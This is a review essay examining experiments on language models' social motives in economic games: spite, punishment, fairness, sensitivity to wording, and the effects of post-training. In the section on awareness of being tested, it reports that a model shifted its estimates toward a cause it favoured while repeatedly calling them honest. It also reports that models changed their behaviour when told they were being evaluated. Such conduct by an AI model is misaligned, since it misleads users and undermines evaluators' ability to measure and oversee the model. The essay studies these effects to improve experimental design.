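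The scores have problems too. Ramamoorthy and colleagues' "gap focus" score is meant to measure how strongly a model favors staying ahead, but in the constant-gap table it is 0 for option A and 1 for every other option. A model that gives up one point to avoid being behind therefore gets the same score as one that gives up eight points to reduce its rival's points to −5.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose B in this table, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues suspect that the models' ethical explanations hide a competitive motive. Mistral Small also reliably chose B, but the researchers call that model fair and cooperative.

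Claude and DeepSeek's gap-focus scores fell in the increasing-gap table even though they kept choosing B, because B scores 0.8 in that table instead of 1. Ramamoorthy and colleagues conclude from the drop that the two models cared less about being ahead. A model that picked B everywhere would have gap-focus scores of 1, 0.8 and 1 across the three tables, and its score for reducing the other model's points would rise from 0.42 to 0.46 and then 0.62. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report the same ups and downs for the models in general, so the payoffs alone might have produced them.

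The paper's "self-first" score is reversed, since it is zero when a model takes as many points as it can. The paper describes Llama 4 Maverick's high score as self-interest, but a high score means that the model gave up more of its own points. Llama also scored high for reducing the other model's points. Together, these scores suggest that Llama sometimes chose C or D, which makes it a better candidate for spite than the paper's interpretation implies.

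The constant-gap and decreasing-gap tables are the best places to look for spite. C and D never give a bigger lead than B there, so no negative value of beta can make them better than B. In the increasing-gap table, C and D do give a bigger lead, so a model that has just learned it is behind might choose one of them to catch up, which would be an extreme form of envy. But Ramamoorthy and colleagues mainly report average scores, which don't show how often Llama made a choice that only spite would explain.

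They also describe a single conversation with a Qwen3 model in more detail. Qwen first chose A, for 5 points. After the other model made an aggressive move, Qwen switched to C, for 1 point, giving up four points to lower its rival's score. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite. Option B would also have put Qwen two points ahead while giving up only one point, so giving up the other three only lowered the rival's score further.

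That choice is consistent with spite, but Qwen might have been retaliating against the aggressive move, or it might have overlooked that B gave the same lead. DeepSeek made a similar mistake in this experiment when it justified choosing D by saying that its rival would finish one point ahead, although −3 against −4 would have put DeepSeek ahead. The prompts also presented the game as an evaluation alongside a competitor, so a model could reasonably assume that it was supposed to win.

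Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about envy. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5 mini's average ratings of its distress at other models' successes were between 6.3 and 6.7, and Claude Haiku's were between 4.9 and 5.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that it would look for weaknesses to exploit in a more intelligent model, yet it was the most modest of the eight models when it compared itself with an imaginary sibling. The questions are worded almost as an envious character would speak, so the answers may show little more than that the models can continue in that voice.

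### Punishing unfairness at almost any price

The evidence that models enforce norms is much better. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared four models with 1,017 people in a third-party punishment game. One player divided 30 points with another and kept between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points could pay a fee, which varied from 0 to 9 points, to reduce the divider's points to zero. Each observer faced all 60 combinations of split and fee. Each model played 1,017 times, each time with a prompt giving the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

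All four models punished more often than people did. The odds that OpenAI's o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds, and those for DeepSeek-R1 were about 45 times. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high. The models were also less sensitive to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more as it rose.

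Envy can't easily explain this jump. An equal split leaves the observer 5 points behind each of the other players, and a 16:14 split leaves the observer 6 points behind one and 4 behind the other, so the total is 10 both times. Punishing the divider removes a gap of 5 points after the equal split and 6 after the 16:14 split. An envious observer should therefore treat the two splits almost identically, while someone with a strict rule against unequal sharing would treat them very differently.

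A wish to make the players more equal doesn't explain the jump either, because punishment turns a 16:14 split into 0:14. The game offered no smaller fine, so its design partly explains why the punishment was so severe. The low stakes may also affect the comparison with people. A human observer's 10 points were worth only a tenth of a yuan in total, but people still punished less as the price rose.

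Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in emotion, so they asked people and models to rate how pleasant and how strong their feelings were before and after each decision. The correlation between pleasant feelings and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, but only −0.19 for people. Punishment was also more common when the questions about feelings were included. They argue that the models use emotion-like states to make decisions, and that this rules out the link being merely inherited from training text.

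The experiment shows that asking about feelings affects what a model does next, but it doesn't rule out training text as the source of this effect. A model that has just written a very negative number is likely to continue as an angry person would, and it could have learned from human writing that angry people punish. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may fall back on a learned rule that unfairness deserves punishment. If so, the models have inherited a human norm without much of the human reluctance to pay to enforce it.

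The assigned personalities may have made the punishments more severe, since they included a score for sensitivity to injustice. In an example from *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 paid $5 to punish someone who had kept $18 of $30. In its explanation, the model mentioned the strong moral identity of the person it was playing.

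Models can also punish less when their decision is private. In the simulations of *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), punishment fell by 16% in that condition. The researchers attribute the difference to concern for reputation, which would make that part of the punishment instrumental. The rest might come from a terminal wish to enforce the norm, or just from habit.

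Models also differ considerably in how much they punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of identical models could give each other resources and spend their own to punish. Claude models punished sparingly and ended up with somewhat more resources, while Gemini models punished so much that they lost resources. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports that some reasoning models punish less than non-reasoning models.

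### Punishing the generous

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for antisocial punishment in six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. Groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game, with the same 20 tokens and 0.4 return as the example above. After each round, a player could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 tokens from the target.

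The table shows how much more punishment players received for each extra token they had contributed. A positive number means that the more generous players received more punishment.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | All ten rounds | First round only | Change in final contribution when punishment was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | −2.20 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −2.32 |
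| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | −2.18 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.51 |

Over the whole game, three of the six models punished generous players more, and the largest model punished them less. Generous players in this game earn less than the others, so envy doesn't explain the punishment. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a regular pattern of spite.

But the pattern is not stable. The 7-billion-parameter model punished generous players more over the whole game but less in the first round. The relationship also changed substantially depending on whether Teo called the penalty "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points". Teo therefore treats antisocial punishment as a secondary finding that needs replication. The software also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number in a model's answer, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

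The small models may have misunderstood the task. The prompt listed each player's contribution and asked for a number for each player, so a model could have just matched large numbers with large numbers. It might also have mistaken the points for a reward, especially when the prompt called them only "points". Teo did not test either possibility.

Teo argues that retaliation, a common explanation for antisocial punishment in people, does not explain it in the models. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero at every model size. However, the punishment prompt that Teo reproduces lists only the current round's contributions. If the models saw only this prompt, they had no record of earlier punishment to retaliate for, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether they would retaliate if they had one.

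A similar problem affects the result for contributions. In the human experiments Teo cites, the possibility of punishment raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, while the models' contributions fell slightly. People know that free riders risk punishment, and they contribute more from the first round. The contribution prompts that Teo reproduces do not mention punishment, so the models may have had no information that free riding could be punished.

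### Testing for spite directly

The evidence for spite in language models is weak. It consists of a few choices that harmed another player for no apparent gain, and confusion or retaliation could explain them. Ramamoorthy, Liu and Teo tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so these experiments also provide little evidence about current models.

Economists have a more direct test, the money-burning game, which Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald described in 2001. A player can pay to destroy some of another player's money and gets nothing in return. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used a version of this game with human players. Each had tokens worth £0.40 and could spend them to reduce the bonuses of people who had completed an earlier task, in some cases with help from a language model. The researchers told the players that nobody would gain money from this, but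 they designed the game to measure resentment of undeserved earnings, which is closer to norm enforcement than to pure spite. No published money-burning experiment seems to have used language models as the players.

Another possible test is the social value orientation slider, which *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* describes. A player makes six choices about how to divide points with someone else. The researcher takes the average amounts for the player and the other person, subtracts 50 from each, and converts their ratio into an angle:

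angle = arctan((other's average − 50) / (own average − 50))

An angle below −12.04 degrees marks a player as competitive. For example, a player who averages 80 points and leaves the other person 40 has an angle of about −18 degrees. The slider doesn't require a story about a rival or an evaluation, but its scores don't show whether a competitive player wants the other person to do badly or wants a bigger lead, which is closer to seeking rank than to spite.

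Options B and C from the constant-gap table would make a better test of spite. The experimenter could offer only those two, say nothing about who is ahead, and make clear that the other player has done nothing yet. The model should also work out both payoffs before it chooses. If it still regularly picked C under different wordings, it would be giving up three points just to make the other player lose three.

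## Whether a game answer shows a motive

Even if a model regularly gave up three points when doing so made another player lose three, it might not want the other player to lose. It might be copying how people play a famous game, reacting to a detail of the wording, giving the answer expected of an assistant being tested, or playing a character from the prompt. The same doubts apply to a model that gives away half of its $10. Researchers can test each explanation by changing one feature of the game and checking whether the choice changes.

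### Recall of famous games

Language models' training text includes a great deal about these games. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) compares a model that relies on this material to a bad student who memorises that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and then can't handle a game with different payoffs. It also raises the possibility that models behave as economic theory predicts because they were trained on the theory. Its main reply is that the models' answers differed from published human results even for experiments in the training text.

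Changing the payoffs is a good way to tell whether a model is trying to earn points or copying people's answers. Bin Tareaf did this with twelve small models. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants points should now reject any offer below 40, while one who is copying people might reject only offers below about a third.

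Only R1-Distill, the one reasoning model in the experiment, set its threshold to match the new payoffs. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

R1-Distill was clearly responding to the payoffs, but it might also care about the other player. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, then by Fehr and Schmidt's formula a responder should reject a share s when:

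s − α(1 − 2s) < 0.4 − 0.4β

A selfish responder accepts offers of 40% or more. A responder with the average human alpha of 0.467 and beta of 0.331 accepts 38% or more. Both would reject 37 points and accept 40, so these offers can't distinguish between them.

Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted offers of 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points by doing so. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorised human threshold. But the model had no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memory of human behaviour should have influenced it most.

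The same model's play in the prisoner's dilemma is better evidence of recall. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is a well-known result for the ordinary game, but here it only lost points. Three of ten models defected in the final round of this modified game.

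But recall doesn't explain everything. Another well-known result is that people's contributions to a public good usually fall over repeated rounds. Of the eleven models for which Bin Tareaf had complete results in this game, only one reproduced the fall, and seven ended up contributing more than they had at the start. Teo also found that contributions stayed flat or rose, and argues that models retrieve a fixed level of strategic reasoning for each type of game.

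Models may still recognise a game that has been disguised. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a game about numbers that add up to 15. The models often identified the original game from the rules alone, and most played about as well as before. Generating new payoffs at random is safer. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) does this to test whether models can calculate a solution.

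Recognising a game might also have little effect on how a model plays it. Bin Tareaf separately asked the models whether they could name each game, and their answers did not predict their play.

Telling a model the name of an experiment can have a much larger effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated the Asch conformity experiment, in which several people working for the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of human participants go along with them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt.

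When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead, so it had not misjudged the lines. It may have known how participants are supposed to behave. The prompt also contained the word "conformity", which the model might have taken as an instruction. When unfamiliar symbols replaced the lines, naming the experiment still raised conformity from zero to 39.2%, so memory of the original task is probably only part of the explanation.

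### Wording and story

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) presented the same games as meetings between friends, colleagues or business leaders. GPT-3.5's choices depended much more on the story than on the payoffs. GPT-4 responded more to the payoffs than GPT-3.5 did, but in the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated fully when the players were friends and hardly at all in the other stories, according to *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025).

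Changing a game's story is a somewhat unfair test, because a person with stable motives might also treat friends better than business rivals. Changing the layout of the prompt is fairer because it gives the player no new information. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, used a paragraph, a bullet list or a table to tell GPT-5.2 that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. Two copies of the model playing the prisoner's dilemma cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bullet list than when it was a paragraph.

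Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Defecting against such an opponent earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the model must have cooperated in nearly every round with the paragraph and defected in nearly every round with the table.

Changing the layout from a paragraph to a bullet list shifted results by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Researchers therefore need to check for each model whether a result holds when the layout changes. Changing how the prompt displayed the game's history had much less effect on GPT-5.2, usually under 10 points.

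Bin Tareaf found something similar. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points and Llama 3.1's by 40. But only 8 of the 71 comparisons that changed the presentation showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 56 of the 111 that changed the content, for example by adding moral language.

Some differences between models also remain when the same game is presented with a different story. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), researchers recast a public goods game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated a lot, and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, still tended to free-ride, although it contributed somewhat more than in the original version.

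### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may try to give the answer its examiner wants. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, avoided part of this problem by measuring values indirectly. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold or, in another version, below it. The user wanted an accurate number in both cases, so any difference between the two sets of estimates showed a preference for the good cause.

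Most models showed some preference. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an estimate below 40 million to trigger the good donation. Its estimates fell from 54 million to 36 million as it reasoned, while it repeatedly called them honest.

Betley and colleagues then told the models, in one added sentence, that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The preference for good causes almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had therefore not been favouring good causes to look good to an evaluator. However, a single sentence about testing can hide a preference that is otherwise easy to measure.

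The effect could go the other way in a dictator game, because an evaluator presumably wants an estimate to be accurate but might want a gift to be generous. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing models' awareness of being tested affected their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. It also points out that asking a model afterwards whether it was in a test does not reveal what it recognised while answering.

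A model's awareness of being tested may also depend on the character it is playing. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a model playing a sceptical character asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethics. This is only suggestive, because the researchers ran each question once per character and asked all of them in one conversation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that newer models were more aware of being in an experiment, which would make the most capable models the hardest to study this way.

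### What models say they value

Asking models about their motives would be easier than inferring them from game answers. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that the two often differ in people.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared how altruistic 24 models said they were with how often they made altruistic choices. The models rated their own altruism at 5.65 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, which converts to 77.5%, and made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time. Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism, but a rating on this scale is not a prediction of how often a model will choose to help.

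The comparison between models is more useful. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic made only slightly more altruistic choices, with a correlation of 0.36 that could easily be due to chance. The choices are also hard to interpret. Andric had the models advise a friend, so they were giving away the friend's money or time. They also had only two options, such as keeping all of $10 or splitting it equally. When an earlier version of the test offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time.

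*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared two models' stated rankings of their values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices. The choices were also more consistent across situations than the stated rankings were across wordings of the question, which is a good reason to prefer games to questionnaires.

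A model's statements can still help predict its choices. Betley and colleagues asked models which leisure activities they preferred and later asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. Leng and Yuan found that models that mention fairness or altruism in their reasoning are more likely to make a generous choice.

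### Assigned roles

Many experiments give the model a character before the game begins. Phelps and Russell assigned GPT-3.5 roles such as a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader". The model gave and cooperated most in the altruistic and cooperative roles, least in the selfish and competitive ones, and an intermediate amount in a neutral role. When playing an altruistic or cooperative role, it also responded to the other player's behavior. But the evidence convincingly supported only three of Phelps and Russell's ten hypotheses.

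In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) went further by giving a model numerical scores for its traits, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5". They adjusted the scores to match 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from economic games. Scores for just three traits, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, were enough to match the human choices closely. The same model could therefore imitate very different people without any mention of altruism, even in roles that decide what another player gets. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not show what motivated the people.

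These experiments test what a model can imitate rather than what it does by default. The persona-inheritance account treats the assistant itself as a character, so a model playing a role may still have a motive in the sense of a stable pattern of choice. The question is whether the pattern remains when the prompt assigns no role, or one unrelated to generosity.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, argue that many persona experiments lack a reliable baseline for this comparison. They had eight models play the dictator game with ten neutral wordings and eight system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). Most models usually split the money equally. Short system prompts, such as one calling the model only a helpful assistant, changed little. DeepSeek's longer prompt made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1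 mini, although the researchers had not asked them to play a generous character.

Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". DeepSeek and Claude split the money about equally in nearly all the variations. Their behaviour is better evidence of a stable pattern, but it could come from a rule of splitting everything in half rather than concern for the recipient.

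### Equal averages from different players

Researchers often compare a model's average choice with the human average, which can be misleading. Suppose ten people each have $10 to divide in a dictator game. Four give nothing and six give $5, so the average gift is $3. A model that gives $3 every time has the same average, even though none of the ten people gave $3.

Something similar happened in Bin Tareaf's experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, the only model that matched the human average in the ultimatum game. Its offers averaged 40% in every run, with a standard deviation that rounded to zero, so it must have made nearly the same offer every time.

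Another measure of similarity can reward a model for always giving the most common human answer. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses the large comparison by Mei and colleagues, in which a random answer from a model was more typical of people than a random human answer. In the example above, a model that always gives $5 would match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people would match each other 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The model would score higher than people do, even though it never gives the answer that 40% of them give. The models in the real comparison also varied less than people, and their answers usually formed a single cluster, while people's formed several.

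A model that gives the same answer every time may still have a motive. A person who strongly believed in equal sharing would also give $5 every time. Running one model a thousand times is more like asking one person a thousand times than asking a thousand people once, so the population average is the wrong benchmark.

### Whether the same objections apply to people

Human experiments have similar weaknesses. People cooperate more in a game when it is called the "community game" than when it is called the "Wall Street game". They also try to work out what the experimenter wants. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 experiment by Martin Orne in which only participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis showed the expected effect. It also cites a 1991 finding that economics students were more likely to play as theory predicts, which resembles the recall problem in models.

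The comparison is fair for meaning, expectations and prior knowledge, but less convincing for changes that carry no information. The name "Wall Street game" suggests how other players will behave, whereas turning a paragraph into a bullet list gives GPT-5.2 no new information. Models have also been trained on far more text about the experiments than most participants have read, and they have no real money at stake. Ye and colleagues accept that every scientific method is sensitive to something, but they say that other fields have developed ways to check for this and that experiments on language models need their own.

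### Designing a better test

Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance which changes a result should survive, try more than two versions of each feature, and test models from several companies before making general claims. An experiment by Bin Tareaf shows why such checks matter. Groups of 24 agents had to agree on a name from a list, and several models agreed at once, apparently without negotiating. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled each agent's list, most groups still agreed, but they negotiated and took longer.

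Researchers running a dictator game could write several neutral versions in advance, assign the model no role and check that it can work out both players' payoffs. They could also tell the model in half of the games that it is being evaluated. They should report the full range of answers, including refusals, because leaving out refusals can distort a comparison. Bose found, for example, that gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide points between two groups, but refused much less often when the prompt gave it a personality.

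Changing the cost of giving would help distinguish concern for the recipient from a rule of equal splitting. Suppose the recipient gets only 50 cents of every dollar the dictator gives up. Each dollar given up then narrows the gap by $1.50 instead of $2, so giving is worthwhile only if beta exceeds two-thirds instead of one-half. A player with a beta of 0.6 would stop giving, while a player who follows the equal-splitting rule would still give half.

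The most convincing result would be a successful prediction about a different game. Jackson and colleagues did this for people by estimating each person's traits from some games and predicting that person's choices in a game left out of the estimate. Researchers could likewise estimate a language model's alpha and beta from a few games and publish a prediction before it plays the next one.

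## What post-training does to social motives

Almost every model in the experiments so far had already been trained as an assistant, so its choices could have come from human writing or from the developer's post-training. Comparing the same model before and after post-training is the most direct way to separate the two. Few researchers have done this with economic games, because companies rarely release the base versions of their best models and base models are also hard to test in games.

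### Who is playing when a base model plays

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so its choice in a game depends on who seems to be making it. The player will probably keep all of the $10 in an economics exam answer but share it in a story about two old friends. Marks and colleagues describe an early way to get a rough assistant from a base model without further training. Researchers placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the model continued in the same manner.

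In an idealised form, a base model's probability of cooperating is an average over the characters who might be playing:

P(cooperate) = sum over characters of P(character, given the text) × P(that character cooperates)

Suppose the text makes it equally likely that a player is kind and cooperates 90% of the time or is selfish and cooperates 10% of the time. The model should then predict cooperation with 50% probability. If the player cooperates once, the odds that the player is kind become nine to one, and the probability of cooperation in the next round rises to 82%. Both figures are predictions about the player, so neither measures how kind the model is.

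### Predicting people before and after post-training

The largest comparison of base and post-trained models, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), tests how well they predict human choices. It covers 120 pairs, each with a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The researchers showed both models the history of a game up to the point where a person had to choose, and recorded the probability each model gave to every option. The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's actual choices counted as the better predictor.

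The main test used 10,050 human decisions from games with several rounds. People bargained over a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller's claims about a product, or played the prisoner's dilemma or the Battle of the Sexes. Two further tests used one-off games and choices between lotteries. The table excludes pairs of models if both predicted poorly or either gave too little probability to the permitted answers.

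| Human decisions | Won by the base model | Won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Trusting a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Haggling over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-off games with two players and two options | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models still won about five comparisons to one in the repeated games when both models received the same prompt. Describing the player as selfish, fair or emotional made little difference, but the layout of the prompt mattered a good deal. Base models put about 90% of their probability on the permitted answers when the prompt ended with a partly completed data field, but less than 10% when it ended in a less structured way.

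The base models' advantage depends on seeing earlier rounds. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round onwards the base models won 82 to 4. A possible reason is that a base model uses each move to infer who is playing, while a post-trained model leans towards one familiar character. In a related explanation, Shapira and colleagues suggest that repeated games bring out retaliation and other behaviour that human raters would not approve of, so post-training lowers the probability the model assigns to it.

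They support this with a formula for the ideal result of a common kind of post-training, in which developers reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / τ)

The reward measures how much raters like an answer, and τ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose a base model playing the dictator game with $10 gives half with a probability of 50%, $2 with a probability of 30% and nothing with a probability of 20%. If the raters' preferences multiply these probabilities by 4, 1 and 1/4, the new probabilities, rescaled to sum to 100%, are about 85%, 13% and 2%. The model now gives half most of the time, much as several of Bin Tareaf's models did, although it has learned no new behaviour.

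The word "normative" in the paper's title covers both fair, cooperative behaviour and the choices game theory prescribes. Shapira and colleagues expect post-training to favour fair and cooperative answers. But their evidence from the one-off games is that post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium (0.41) than base models' predictions did (0.28). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, so the result doesn't show that post-trained models expect people to be fairer or more cooperative.

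A model can also predict that people will retaliate without retaliating when it plays the game itself. There is much less evidence about how base models play, though Teo found that instruction-tuned Qwen models made higher opening contributions in the public goods game than their base versions did. This fits with post-training making models more generous, at least in one small family.

### Biases that came with chatbot training

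*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025) provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 moral dilemmas to several language models and 285 Americans. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, for example by asking whether to save water during a drought. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models gave altruistic answers to these more often than people did.

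In the other dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models strongly preferred doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Affonso cites a bias of 45 percentage points for the models and 5 for people. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. The chatbot version had both biases and the version without any post-training had neither, which is good evidence that post-training introduced them in this family of models. The comparison didn't cover the altruism, so it doesn't establish where that came from, but the researchers suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless also produced it.

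A bias towards "no" could be mistaken for a social motive. In the ultimatum game, a responder that tends to say "no" will seem envious if it is asked whether to accept an offer. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 might have had this bias, since they rejected even equal splits in Bin Tareaf's experiment. An experimenter could check by asking half of the time whether the responder wants to reject the offer. A responder biased towards "no" would reject fewer offers under that wording, while an envious one would reject the same offers under both.

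### Training a model to be selfish or moral

Developers can also try to give a model a particular social preference. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried this with GPT-4o, which had already been through OpenAI's post-training. In a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move, GPT-4o answered cooperation with cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. It remained highly cooperative when prompted to be self-interested.

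Lu and colleagues then trained two new versions, with 400 examples each. The selfish version learned from examples that maximised its own expected points. The moral version learned from a formula that gives equal weight to two questions, how much a strategy would earn against real people and how much it would earn if everyone used it:

U = ½ × (expected points against people) + ½ × (expected points if the other player does the same)

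Each example showed the reasoning as well as the answer. In one, two players choose in turn whether to cooperate or defect. They get 81 points each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. A selfish second player should always defect, because 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. The first player's best choice depends on how the second is likely to respond. Lu and colleagues assumed that 28% of people cooperate if the first player cooperates, and that 11% cooperate even if the first player defects. On average, cooperating first then earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points and defecting first earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7, so even a selfish first player should cooperate.

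All the examples came from this one game, so the trust and ultimatum games test whether the new preferences carried over. The table shows how often each player made the choice, averaged over six sets of payoffs.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
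| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: sends money | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The selfish version learned to exploit a cooperative partner every time in the game it had trained on, but it was much less consistent elsewhere. A selfish receiver in the trust game would never return any money, but this version returned some in about a third of cases when keeping the money was worth 80 points and in about three quarters when keeping it was worth 90.

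In the ultimatum game, the least generous offer gave the responder 15 points, and rejecting it gave both players 10. The original GPT-4o accepted this offer 54% of the time. After being trained to be selfish, the model always rejected it, even though this left it with 5 fewer points. The moral version also missed its target, accepting only about half of the unequal offers. Lu and colleagues explain that a player who follows their moral formula should accept any offer.

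The selfish version also did not apply its training reliably within the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it opened by cooperating, although the beliefs it stated about the other player implied that cooperating would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues think its training included too many examples in which cooperating first was the best move. The test format may also have contributed. The training examples wrote out the calculation before answering, but the original tests allowed only 20 characters for a reply, and the new versions seem to have been tested under the same conditions.

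Estimates of the models' preferences also suggest that this training only partly replaced the old ones. GPT-4o's guilt weight (beta) fell from 0.61 to 0.22 in the selfish version and 0.44 in the moral one, even though the training examples for both versions gave guilt no weight. Lu and colleagues used inequality aversion only to filter their examples, most of which they chose because an inequality-averse player would have acted differently.

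Their pricing experiment shows that a more cooperative model isn't always better for other people. When two sellers received a prompt that hinted at collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to what a monopolist would charge. The selfish version set lower prices, and the moral version set the lowest. Cooperation between sellers comes at their customers' expense, and two-player games can't measure that harm because they don't include customers.

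Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with rewards instead of worked examples. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 episodes. A selfish version earned rewards for its own points, and a utilitarian version for both players' combined points. A rule-following version lost reward if it defected against a partner who had just cooperated.

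These moral rewards lead to different behaviour. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who counts both players' points gets 6 from cooperating with a cooperator and 5 from defecting. If the other player defects, it gets 5 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. It should therefore always cooperate, even with someone who exploits it. The rule-following player may retaliate, which is closer to how people behave.

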